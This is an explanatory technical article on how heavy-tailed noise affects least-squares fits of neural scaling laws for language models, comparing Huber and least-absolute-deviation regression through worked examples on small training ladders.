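# Heavy-tailed noise, least squares and robust regression in fitting neural scaling laws

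## What is being fitted, and where does noise enter?

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a neural network's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. Because a large training run is expensive and usually happens only once, language model developers first train a set of much smaller models (a training ladder), fit a scaling law to the results, and extend the curve to the planned size.

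The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

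### The formula and its residuals

Most work on the subject uses a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data; Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on finite data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Training compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is roughly 6ND, so a simpler law, L = E + A/C^α, can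 use C alone.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original fit from a reconstructed part of its data, estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, these values give a loss of 2.530 nats, which is 0.713 above the floor, E. For Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues' own large model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, they give 1.974 nats, or 0.157 above the floor. Using 4,900 times the compute therefore lowers the predicted loss by a little over half a nat. At Chinchilla's scale, doubling compute again (split evenly between size and data) lowers it by only about 0.018 nats. A forecast error of 0.01 nats is thus equivalent to more than half a doubling of compute, which is why people care about errors that look tiny on a plot.

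Fitting means choosing the five constants so that the curve passes close to the observed losses. The residual for each run is the observed loss minus the fitted loss. Many fits instead use the log-residual, the difference between the logarithms of the two losses, which is close to the percentage error when the gap is small. Least squares minimizes the sum of squared residuals, so a residual ten times larger than another adds a hundred times as much to the sum.

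The residuals contain whatever the formula gets wrong as well as noise. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) fits 116 training runs across four architectures of looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers several times. A single law with six constants for all the runs left a root-mean-square residual of 0.010 nats and a largest residual of 0.036. Separate laws for the four architectures, with twenty constants in all, left every residual below 0.007. Fourteen extra constants can absorb only about 7% of purely random scatter in a set that size, so most of the larger residuals came from forcing one shape onto four slightly different curves, which statisticians call misspecification. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, recommends looking at the residuals as well as the exponent, because a systematic pattern in them suggests a missing change of regime,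 an effect of the data mixture or an artefact of the optimiser.

### Why distance magnifies error

For simplicity, suppose the irreducible loss E is known exactly, and the logarithm of the excess loss (the part above E) falls linearly with the logarithm of compute. Five training runs are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. If the largest run's excess loss is 1% too high, the least-squares line rises by 0.6% at that run and by 2.2% at 10^24 FLOPs. If all five runs have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1%, the line has a standard error of about 0.8% at 10^20 FLOPs and 3.2% at 10^24.

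Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that estimating the floor adds further uncertainty, which is linked to the uncertainty in the slope. Over a short range, a low floor with slow decay looks much like a higher floor with fast decay, and the two curves diverge only beyond that range. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built a synthetic ladder on which two curves had fitting errors within 1% of the best attainable, but at 300 times the training range differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes Hoffmann and colleagues' real runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts held-out runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens.

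### Three kinds of data

People arguing about noise in scaling laws often confuse three kinds of data: the loss at each step of one run, the final losses of many runs, and benchmark scores. Each kind is prone to different errors.

Within a single run, the training software logs a loss at each step, after processing one batch of text. The logged loss fluctuates and occasionally spikes. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (Tian and Paquette, 2026) shows that the ordinary fluctuations follow the order of the training data and stay the same when the random starting weights change, whereas spikes can move to different steps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on its open language models, has unusually full records of spikes. It measures how far each loss is above the recent median, in units that match a standard deviation when the noise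 is normal, and counts an episode whenever that distance exceeds 5. Independent normal noise would produce about 0.06 readings above 5 in 210,000 steps. The first phase of the largest model's training lasted that long and had 83 episodes on the path that led to the final model. Half of the episodes lasted four steps or fewer, but the median episode peaked at about 17 units and the largest at about 950.

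Errors within a run are also correlated from step to step. On a branch of training that the K2 Team later discarded, for example, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. A regression that assumed independent errors would treat this one event as 151 separate ones.

Most scaling laws are instead fitted to one final loss from each of many runs. Hoffmann and colleagues smoothed each training curve before taking its end point. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, averaged the last five checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A four-step spike halfway through a run does not directly affect a final loss obtained this way, but a badly chosen learning rate, an unlucky seed, or an instability that did lasting damage can. *Theoretical Foundations of Scaling Law in Familial Models*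 (2025) justifies a robust fit by pointing to transient spikes in training runs, "particularly in early phases". That is a weak reason when fitting final losses, since an early spike has usually gone by the end. It is a better reason when the fit includes measurements from the middle of training, as in *LLMs on the Line* (2025), which uses 200 to 800 checkpoints from throughout training.

A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, so it lies between 0 and 100%. It can change sharply even when the loss does not. *K2-Horizon* reports that, during the training of a 3.7-billion-parameter model, scores fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at the same checkpoint. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint.

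### What makes a tail heavy

Heavy-tailed noise produces extreme values much more often than normally distributed noise does. The Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is bell-shaped like the normal distribution, but its tails thin out more slowly, and those of the Cauchy distribution thin out more slowly still. The Cauchy distribution has no standard deviation, so to compare all three fairly, the table measures typical error by the median absolute error, the size that half of all errors exceed.

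| Size of error | Normal | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 times the median | 1 in 23 | 1 in 9.5 | 1 in 5 |
| More than 5 times the median | 1 in 1,340 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 8 |
| More than 10 times the median | 1 in 65 billion | 1 in 215 | 1 in 16 |

In a ladder of 100 runs, an error ten times the typical size essentially never occurs under normal noise. Under the Student-t, somewhat fewer than half of such ladders contain at least one, and under the Cauchy each ladder contains about six on average.

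Both of these alternatives are heavy-tailed, but only the Student-t has a finite variance. For large x, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks like 1/x³ for this Student-t and like 1/x for the Cauchy, and the variance is finite only if that chance shrinks faster than 1/x². With finite variance, averaging reduces the spread at the usual rate, so the average of 100 errors has a tenth of the spread of one. The average of 100 Cauchy errors is as spread out as a single Cauchy error. Someone who reports "heavy tails" in training losses may mean either kind, and averaging more runs loses its usual benefit only when the variance is infinite.

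"Power law" can describe either the curve or the noise, which causes some confusion. In a scaling law, expected loss above the floor falls as a power of size or data. In power-law noise, the frequency of errors falls as a power of their magnitude. Neither implies the other, and points can scatter around an exact power-law curve with normal errors. Tian and Paquette give an example from a toy model, a linear regression whose inputs have power-law sizes. With an exponent of 0.3, raising the learning rate makes training diverge without spikes, whereas with 0.9, spikes appear before it diverges. The expected loss is smooth and the usual scaling analysis applies in both cases.

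### From loss to capability

Most people outside a laboratory want a capability forecast rather than a model's loss. A capability forecast predicts what future models will do, usually as a benchmark score or the length of task a model can complete. There are two ways to make one.

The longer route predicts loss first, then converts it to accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models (four sizes, each with four amounts of data), using about 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used the formula above to predict each target's "task loss", its loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. They then converted task loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve, fitted by least squares to about 1,400 checkpoints. Across eight benchmarks, the forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger.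 Noise enters through both the losses and the scores, and the S-shaped curve magnifies errors in predicted loss where it is steep and reduces them where it is flat. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) studies task-specific alternatives to loss that also change smoothly during training.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fit the score directly in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They set the negative logarithm of accuracy equal to A/C^α, after adjusting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. Their average error on twelve benchmarks was about 2 points, for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. They argue that predicting loss first and then accuracy compounds the errors of two fits. Bhagia and colleagues, however, had average errors above 30 points when they predicted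 accuracy from model size and data in one step. The two results are hard to compare because Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated much further, to a 7-billion-parameter model with about 80 times the compute of the largest run in their fit.

A direct forecast can also plot the scores of leading models against their release dates. These models don't form a ladder, because each has its own data and methods. A point far above the trend line may reflect a measurement error or a real advance.

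### Two separate questions

Whether the errors have tails heavy enough to spoil a least-squares fit may depend on whether the data are logged losses, final losses or scores.

Robust regression limits the influence of large residuals, but whether this improves forecasts is an empirical question. Least absolute deviations (LAD) minimises the sum of absolute residuals, while the Huber loss is quadratic for residuals up to a threshold δ and linear beyond it. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) lists scaling-law papers that minimise squared, absolute and Huber losses.

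A robust fit might forecast better even when the noise is mild. Hoffmann and colleagues found the Huber loss's robustness important for predicting held-out runs, but the loss mostly down-weighted low-compute runs, which their formula fitted less well. Its robustness therefore protected the fit more against an error in the formula than against noise. By contrast, *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) cites heavy-tailed residuals as its reason for using a Huber fit, and traces them to runs near saturation, where a small absolute error becomes a large error in the logarithm. Even when the noise is very heavy-tailed, robust regression may not help much if most of the forecast error comes from the curve bending beyond the last run.

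## What do heavy-tailed errors do to a least-squares fit?

A least-squares forecast from a straight-line fit is a weighted sum of the values in the training ladder. The weights depend only on how much compute each run used, so a run's loss gets the same weight whether it is accurate or wildly wrong. This causes most of the damage that heavy-tailed noise can do to the forecast.

### How much each run counts

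Suppose for now that the irreducible loss E is zero. The law L = A/C^α is then a straight line on logarithmic axes. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a run's compute and y the natural logarithm of its loss (its log-loss), with averages x̄ and ȳ over the n runs. The line with the smallest sum of squared residuals passes through the point (x̄, ȳ) and has slope

b = Σ(x_j − x̄)y_j / S_xx, where S_xx = Σ(x_j − x̄)²

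The forecast at a target x* is ȳ + b(x* − x̄). Each y_j appears in it twice, once in the average and once in the slope. Collecting the two terms gives

forecast = Σ w_j y_j, where w_j = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(x_j − x̄)/S_xx

In an appendix to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) work through this algebra to show how errors in small runs affect a large-scale forecast. If the log-loss of run j is off by ε, the forecast is off by exactly w_j ε.

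Suppose five runs use 10^17, 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs and have log-losses of 1.24, 1.12, 1.00, 0.88 and 0.76. They lie exactly on a line that falls by 0.12 per decade (a tenfold increase in compute). The target is 10^24 FLOPs, where the line reaches 0.40. In nats, the loss falls from 3.46 at the smallest run to 2.14 at the largest and 1.49 at the target.

Here x̄ is 19, S_xx is 10 and x* − x̄ is 5, so w_j = 0.2 + 0.5(x_j − 19). From the smallest run to the largest, the weights are −0.8, −0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. They add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the five log-losses is 0.40, which matches the fitted line's value at the target. The two smallest runs have negative weights because a higher loss in a small run makes the line steeper, and a steeper line is lower at the target.

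The weights grow as the target moves further from the ladder. At 10^22 FLOPs, one decade past the ladder, they range only from −0.4 to 0.8. They also depend on how much compute the ladder spans. In the earlier example of five runs between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs, the largest run had a weight of 2.2 at 10^24, so a 1% error became 2.2%. Widening the ladder from two decades to four cuts that weight to 1.2.

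Runs near the middle matter much less. Lourie and colleagues give an example with four evenly spaced sizes and a forecast one step beyond the last. From smallest to largest, the runs have weights of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 in the forecast, so an error in the second run has no effect on it.

### What the Gauss-Markov theorem promises

The usual defence of least squares is the Gauss-Markov theorem. It assumes that the formula is right and that the errors average zero, have the same finite variance and are uncorrelated. Least squares then has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator that is a weighted sum of the observations, with weights fixed in advance. For the five-run ladder, the variance of the forecast is Σw_j² = 2.7 times that of a single run, so its standard deviation is 1.64 times as large. No other unbiased forecast with fixed weights has a smaller one.

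The theorem holds even when the errors are not normal, for example when they follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has finite variance. But it compares least squares only with other weighted sums of the observations. A median is not such a sum, because the observation it picks out depends on the values themselves, so the theorem leaves open whether a fit based on medians would do better. Least squares is the best of all unbiased estimators only when the errors are normal.

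If the errors have infinite variance, so does every weighted sum of the data, and none can be chosen for having the smallest variance. Hallin, Swan and colleagues (2012) point out in *One-Step R-Estimation in Linear Models with Stable Errors* that least squares then loses its theoretical justification and, worse, no longer improves at its usual rate as data accumulate.

### Heavy tails with finite variance

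As long as the noise has finite variance, least squares is still consistent, meaning that its estimates converge on the true values as the number of runs, n, grows. For a formula with a few constants, the estimation error shrinks at the usual rate of n^−1/2. Heavy tails reduce the efficiency of least squares, which is the best attainable variance divided by the estimator's own.

A Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has variance ν/(ν − 2) in units of its squared scale, so its variance is 3 when ν = 3. The variance of the least-squares forecast is this error variance times Σw_j², or 3 × Σw_j².

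The best attainable variance depends on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood of the data changes as the fitted line moves. The density of an error r is proportional to (1 + r²/3)^−2, and the derivative of its negative logarithm is 4r/(3 + r²). The Fisher information is the average square of that derivative, (ν + 1)/(ν + 3), which is 2/3 for ν = 3. The variance of the best possible fit is proportional to the reciprocal, 1.5, while the variance of the least-squares fit is proportional to the error variance, 3. Least squares is therefore 50% efficient and needs twice as many runs as the best possible fit to reach the same precision.

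The derivative also shows why least squares loses efficiency. In least squares, a residual of 10 pulls on the line ten times as hard as a residual of 1. In the best fit, it pulls only about 0.39 times as hard, because a residual that large is probably noise.

| Degrees of freedom | Variance factor, least squares | Best possible factor | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 80% |
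| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 2.1 | 21 | 1.65 | 8% |

Finite variance is thus compatible with anything from a negligible loss to a severe one, and statisticians have disagreed about which part of this range matters in practice. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002), Peter Huber recalls having to persuade John Tukey to include the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom in a large simulation study in 1970–71. Tukey considered it too close to the normal to be worth including. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that its tails were too long to be of practical interest. Huber thought the truth was somewhere in between. He also reports Tukey's view that all efficiencies between 90% and 100% are nearly the same to someone who only uses a method. By that standard, Student-t noise with 10 degrees of freedom is no reason to give up least squares.

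A few bad runs among many good ones can harm a least-squares fit as much as a smoothly heavy tail. Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in 95% of runs and 10 in the other 5%. The overall variance is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, so the fitted coefficients have 5.95 times the variance they would have if every run were good. Discarding the bad runs, if we knew which they were, would reduce that factor to about 1.05. Yet a ladder of 20 such runs has a 36% chance of containing no bad run, and its residuals would then look normal. Huber credits Tukey with recognising in 1960 that departures from normality too small to detect reliably could have large effects on standard methods.

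The central limit theorem makes a forecast's error roughly normal when it averages over many runs, but a five-run ladder is too small to rely on this. With Student-t errors of 3 degrees of freedom, the chance of a very large forecast error is about Σ|w_j|³ = 2.6 times the chance of an equally large error in a single run. Such a miss usually comes from a large error in one run, which is the largest run about two-thirds of the time and the smallest about a fifth of the time. A standard error computed as though the noise were normal would badly understate how often these misses happen.

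Finite variance may also be too weak a condition when the curve is very flexible. Han and Wellner (2017), in *Convergence rates of least squares regression estimators with heavy-tailed errors*, study fits that choose from a whole class of curves. They measure how rich the class is with an exponent between 0 and 2. When that exponent is 1, the average of |error|³ must be finite to guarantee the rate that normal errors would give. With only a finite variance, the guaranteed rate drops from n^−1/3 to n^−1/4, and for some classes least squares is that slow. A scaling law with five constants is far simpler than these classes. But their result also requires the errors to be independent of the inputs, which would fail in a ladder whose small runs were noisier than its large ones.

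### When the variance is infinite

Stable distributions are the standard model of infinite-variance noise. Adding independent errors from a stable distribution gives another error of the same shape, only wider. A tail index α, unrelated to the exponent α in a scaling law, sets how heavy the tails are. The normal distribution has α = 2 and the Cauchy has α = 1. For α between 1 and 2, the chance of an error larger than r shrinks like 1/r^α, so the mean is finite but the variance is not.

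For symmetric stable noise with α above 1, *Fractional absolute moments of heavy tailed distributions* (2013) gives the exact distribution of the least-squares errors in the slope and intercept. Each is itself stable, with the same α as the noise. The same reasoning applies to the forecast, whose error has a spread of

(Σ|w_j|^α)^(1/α)

times that of a single run. Now suppose a developer trains the whole ladder k times over. Every weight becomes k times smaller, and there are k times as many of them, so the sum changes by a factor of k × k^−α. Taking the power 1/α gives k^−(1−1/α). The error thus shrinks like n^−(1−1/α), which is the familiar n^−1/2 only when α = 2.

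The table shows this for the five-run example. Spread is given as a multiple of a single run's spread, and the 500 runs are 100 copies of each of the original five.

| Tail index α | Error shrinks like | Extra runs needed to halve it | Forecast spread, 5 runs | Forecast spread, 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | n^−1/2 | 4 times as many | 1.64 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | n^−1/3 | 8 times as many | 2.02 | 0.43 |
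| 1.2 | n^−1/6 | 64 times as many | 2.53 | 1.17 |
| 1 (Cauchy) | does not shrink | no number is enough | 3.20 | 3.20 |

With Cauchy noise, a forecast from 500 runs is no more precise than one from 5. With α = 1.5 the extra runs help, but the forecast from 500 runs is still nearly three times as uncertain as under normal noise. Below α = 1, more data make the forecast less precise. At α = 0.5, the average of 100 errors is 100 times as spread out as a single error.

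The slow rate reflects the size of the largest error. Among n errors with tail index α, the largest is typically around n^(1/α) times the usual size, or about 22 times for 100 runs and α = 1.5. Averaging divides this by 100, which leaves 0.22, the same value as n^(−1/3) at n = 100. One error is therefore large enough to account for the error in the average.

*The Conjugate Domain Dichotomy* (Agiropoulos, 2026) reaches a matching rate by a different route. Clipping every error at n^(1/α) gives the noise a finite variance that grows like n^((2−α)/α) as data accumulate. Dividing n by this variance gives a measure of the information in the data, which still grows without limit for any α above 1. The observations therefore contain enough information for a good estimate, and the problem is that least squares squares the residuals. The paper also shows that the error of least squares grows without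 bound, while that of a Huber fit does not, in regressions where the number of constants grows in proportion to the number of observations. A scaling law has only a handful of constants, so this second result does not cover it.

Changing the weights in a linear estimator doesn't solve the problem. Ibragimov's *Efficiency of linear estimators* shows that the plain average is still the best linear unbiased estimator of a mean unless the tails are extremely heavy. In regression, some weightings can improve somewhat on least squares. Blattberg and Sargent examined a class of them in 1971, alongside a fit that minimises absolute errors, as Oorschot (2021) recounts in *Tail dependence of OLS*. But Hallin and colleagues note that linear unbiased estimators in general converge at a rate that depends on the tail index α and is slower than n^−1/2. Least absolute deviations, which is not a linear estimator,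 keeps the n^−1/2 rate for every α.

These rates describe what happens as n grows, but most ladders are small. Going from 20 runs to 80 would cut the error by 50% under normal noise and by 37% with α = 1.5, which is a modest difference. For a developer who can afford only one ladder, the size of the worst error in it matters more than the rate.

### Influence and breakdown

Statisticians use two measures to describe how an estimate responds to bad data, without assuming any particular distribution for the bad part. One is the influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced. It gives the effect of a very small amount of contamination at a chosen point z:

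IF(z) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_z) − T(F)] / ε

F is the distribution of the good data, δ_z puts all its probability on the point z, and T is the estimate as a function of the distribution. The formula gives the change in the estimate when copies of z replace a tiny share ε of the data, divided by ε.

The influence of a value z on an ordinary average is its distance from the mean. A run with residual r has influence n × w_j × r on a least-squares forecast, which in the five-run ladder is −4r at the smallest size and 6r at the largest. If runs at the largest size with residual r made up 1% of a big data set, they would move the forecast by about 0.06r.

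Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2023) explain in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data* that the derivative of a squared residual grows in proportion to the residual, so one outlier can have an arbitrarily large effect on the least-squares solution. The influence function of a median levels off, because moving an observation that is already above the median further up doesn't change the median.

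The other measure is the breakdown point, which Hampel (1971) defined in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* using distances between probability distributions. Most people now use a simpler version for finite samples, which Davies and Gather's *The Breakdown Point* traces to Donoho (1982) and Donoho and Huber (1983). In this version, an adversary replaces m of the n observations in a data set with any values, and the breakdown point is the smallest share m/n that lets the adversary move the estimate arbitrarily far.

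One corrupted run (m = 1) is enough to break least squares. Adding t to the log-loss of run j shifts the forecast by w_j t, so unless w_j is zero, the adversary can make the shift arbitrarily large by increasing t. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n, or 20% for five runs and 1% for a hundred. For the median of five numbers it is 3/5, because with only two corrupted values the median still lies within the range of the three good ones. Some texts, including Loh (2023), *Robust statistics*, give slightly lower figures because they count the most bad points that still leave the estimate bounded. By that definition, the average has a breakdown point of 0.

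A breakdown point of 1/n shows that a least-squares fit could fail, but to tell whether a particular fit has failed, one has to know how large the errors were and which runs had them. The definition concerns arbitrarily bad data, and Loh calls breakdown "a very rough notion" that has nothing to do with the distribution. Least squares has the same breakdown point even when the noise is exactly normal, in which case no unbiased method has lower variance. In the five-run ladder, an error of 0.01 in the smallest run moves the forecast by 0.008, which hardly matters.

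Training losses can't be arbitrarily high in practice, either. A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats, and a trained model with a loss much above that would be very strange. If the smallest run in the ladder had this loss, its log-loss would be 1.14 too high and the forecast at 10^24 FLOPs would fall from 1.49 nats to 0.60, so even a bounded error can make the forecast useless. Nobody would leave such a run in the fit, though, so the dangerous errors are those too small to be obvious.

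Huber, who helped create the finite-sample definition, thought that people had come to overvalue high breakdown points in regression. He considered it just as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as to use uncritically a method with one below 5%. Hampel likewise wanted the measure to be "a flexible tool adapted to the requirement of specific problems". For a scaling-law forecast, the weights w_j are usually more informative than the breakdown point, because they show how much an error of a given size in a given run shifts the forecast.

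### One bad run in five

Suppose that one of the five runs has a log-loss 0.25 too high, perhaps because of a poor learning rate, which raises its loss in nats by 28%. The table shows how the least-squares result depends on which run has the error. The correct forecast is 0.40 and the correct slope is −0.12 per decade.

| Run that is 0.25 too high | Weight | Forecast log-loss at 10^24 | Slope per decade |
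|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | −0.8 | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| 10^18 | −0.3 | 0.325 | −0.145 |
| 10^19 | 0.2 | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| 10^20 | 0.7 | 0.575 | −0.095 |
| 10^21 | 1.2 | 0.70 | −0.07 |

If the smallest run is the bad one, the forecast drops to 0.20, or 1.22 nats instead of 1.49. One badly trained small model makes the large model look better than it will be. The true line reaches 0.20 only at about 46 times the target's compute. The same error in the largest run makes the forecast too pessimistic, and by a larger margin.

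You can't tell from the residuals which run is at fault. When the smallest run is 0.25 too high, the fitted line tilts up toward it, and the residuals from the smallest run to the largest are 0.10, −0.10, −0.05, 0 and 0.05. The bad run is only 0.10 from the line, and its good neighbor is just as far away on the other side, so someone who planned to delete the run with the largest residual would have to choose between the two. This happens because the runs at the ends of the ladder have the most leverage and so pull the line closest to themselves.

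An unlucky training run usually has too high a loss, because a run can fall short of the best result for its size by much more than it can beat it. This may happen most easily at the small end of a ladder. Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size). At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries equally few settings at every size will therefore tend to get small-model losses that are too high, and a straight-line fit to them will predict losses that are too low for larger models. Repeating small runs takes little compute, though, so the problem is also easiest to fix at that end.

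The direction of the error depends on fixing E at zero. If the fit also estimates E, the same bad run at 10^17 FLOPs makes the curve appear to fall steeply at first and then flatten. Least squares on the log-losses then estimates E, the irreducible loss, at about 2.1 nats and forecasts a log-loss of about 0.7, which is much too pessimistic. This curve also fits the five points better than the straight line does, with about a fifth of the squared error. Estimates of E can vary widely even when no run is disastrous. Lourie and colleagues found this when they fitted separate scaling laws to independent samples of 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters.

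## How do Huber, least-absolute-deviation and other robust fits behave?

Robust regression keeps the scaling-law formula but changes the penalty on residuals. If the log-loss of the smallest run in the earlier five-run ladder is 0.25 too high, least squares gives a forecast of 0.20 at 10^24 FLOPs, where the correct forecast is 0.40. Least absolute deviations (LAD) gives exactly 0.40, and a Huber fit with a threshold of 0.01 gives 0.38. Both robust fits lose this accuracy if the bad run is moved to a sufficiently extreme scale.

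### How the two penalties work

LAD chooses the line that minimizes Σ|r_j|, where r_j is the residual of run j. If the line rises slightly, the absolute residual of every run above it shrinks by the same amount, however far away the run is. In the example, the line through the four good runs has a total absolute residual of 0.25, all from the bad run. If that line pivots about the run at 10^20 FLOPs, three decades from the bad run, then for every 3 units it moves toward the bad run, it moves 2, 1 and 1 units away from the other three good runs. This increases the total, so the line stays where it is, and it would also stay there if the bad run were 2.5 too high.

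As a formula, the Huber loss is

ρ_δ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ|r| − δ²/2 if |r| > δ

The derivative of the Huber loss equals the residual r up to the threshold δ and has a constant magnitude of δ beyond it, so no run can pull on the line harder than a run at distance δ. *Robust Regression in R* (Fox and Weisberg, 2018) describes the usual way to compute the fit, which is repeated weighted least squares. A run with a residual inside the threshold gets a weight of 1, and a run outside it gets δ/|r|. Each fit gives new residuals and therefore new weights, and the process repeats until the line stops changing.

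The example has an exact answer. A bad run beyond the threshold adds a constant pull of δ to a least-squares fit of the four good runs. Those runs have an average x of 19.5 and an S_xx of 5, so the pull moves the forecast at x* = 24 by

δ × [1/4 + (24 − 19.5)(17 − 19.5)/5] = −2δ

The forecast is therefore 0.40 − 2δ until δ reaches 0.1. At that point every residual is within the threshold, and the Huber fit matches the least-squares fit.

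| Threshold δ | Final weight of the bad run | Forecast log-loss at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (LAD) | Near 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 29% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 or more (least squares) | 100% | 0.20 |

### Choosing δ requires a noise scale

The behavior of a Huber fit depends on how large its threshold is relative to the noise. Suppose the threshold is 0.01. If log-losses scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.002, the threshold is five standard deviations, and the fit is least squares with protection against gross errors. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the threshold is a fifth of a standard deviation, and the fit is close to LAD. A fixed threshold, such as the 0.001 that Hoffmann and colleagues used on log-losses, therefore behaves differently on runs with little noise than on noisier ones.

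The textbook choice is δ = 1.345σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Since σ is unknown, Fox and Weisberg suggest estimating it as the median absolute residual divided by 0.6745. This estimate is correct for normal noise and ignores the size of the largest residuals, but it works poorly with as few as five runs. In the example, the least-squares residuals have a median size of 0.05, which gives an estimated σ of 0.074 and a threshold of 0.0997. The resulting Huber forecast is 0.2006, barely different from least squares, because the bad run has inflated the residuals of its good neighbors and so raised the threshold. Re-estimating the scale after every fit shrinks δ by only about 0.3% each time, so software that stops when the changes become small may stop with δ close to its starting value.

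Starting from the LAD line instead makes the estimated scale too small. Here it is zero, because four of the five residuals are zero. Real data would rarely have four runs exactly on a line, but a LAD line can always pass exactly through at least two, and in a small ladder those two zero residuals lower the median.

He, Jureckova and colleagues (1988), in *Tail Behavior of Regression Estimators and Their Breakdown Points*, warn that a poor enough scale estimate can ruin a Huber estimator. A bad threshold can also make a robust fit worse than least squares. Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance*, found conditions in which least squares and a well-tuned Huber fit reach the best attainable prediction error as data grows. Under the same conditions, LAD and a Huber fit with an untuned threshold never reach it,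 however much data they have. Their regressions have about as many coefficients as observations, penalize large coefficients, and are tested on data with the same share of outliers as the training data, so the result shows the risk of poor tuning but may not carry over to scaling laws.

### The price and the gain

The large-sample variance of LAD estimates depends on the error distribution only through f(0), the density of the errors at zero. The variance factor is 1/(4f(0)²) for LAD and the error variance for least squares. Normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 have f(0) = 0.399, so the factor is 1.57 for LAD and 1 for least squares. LAD is then 64% as efficient as least squares, and its standard errors are about a quarter larger. Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom have f(0) = 0.368, so the factor is 1.85 for LAD, 3 for least squares and 1.5 for the best possible fit.

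For a Huber fit, the factor is the average squared pull divided by the square of the share of errors within the threshold. In the table, the threshold is 1.345 times the scale calculated from the median absolute error. The second row is for the mixture from the last section, in which 5% of runs have errors ten times as large as the rest.

| Noise | Least squares | Huber | LAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
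| Normal, with 5% bad runs | 5.95 | 1.23 | 1.72 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3.00 | 1.59 | 1.85 |
| Cauchy | Infinite | 3.51 | 2.47 |

If the noise is normal, least squares needs only about 95% of the runs to match the precision of the Huber fit, and 64% to match LAD. Tukey regarded efficiencies between 90% and 100% as nearly the same, so by his standard the Huber fit loses almost no efficiency. It also beats LAD in every row except the last. LAD is better only when the tails are extremely heavy, or when the estimate of the noise scale can't be trusted, since LAD doesn't need one.

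These figures assume a large sample and noise that is the same at every scale. Fox and Weisberg caution that the usual variance estimates for such fits are unreliable in small samples, and recommend bootstrapping, which means refitting to many resampled versions of the data. But a ladder of five runs is too small for even bootstrapping to help much.

### A bad run at an extreme scale

Now suppose the developer trains the smallest model with 10^15 FLOPs instead of 10^17. The other four runs stay at 10^18 to 10^21, and the smallest is again 0.25 above the true line. The LAD line now passes through the bad run and the run at 10^20, and it forecasts 0.20. A Huber fit with δ = 0.01 also forecasts 0.20. Least squares forecasts 0.22, which is slightly better.

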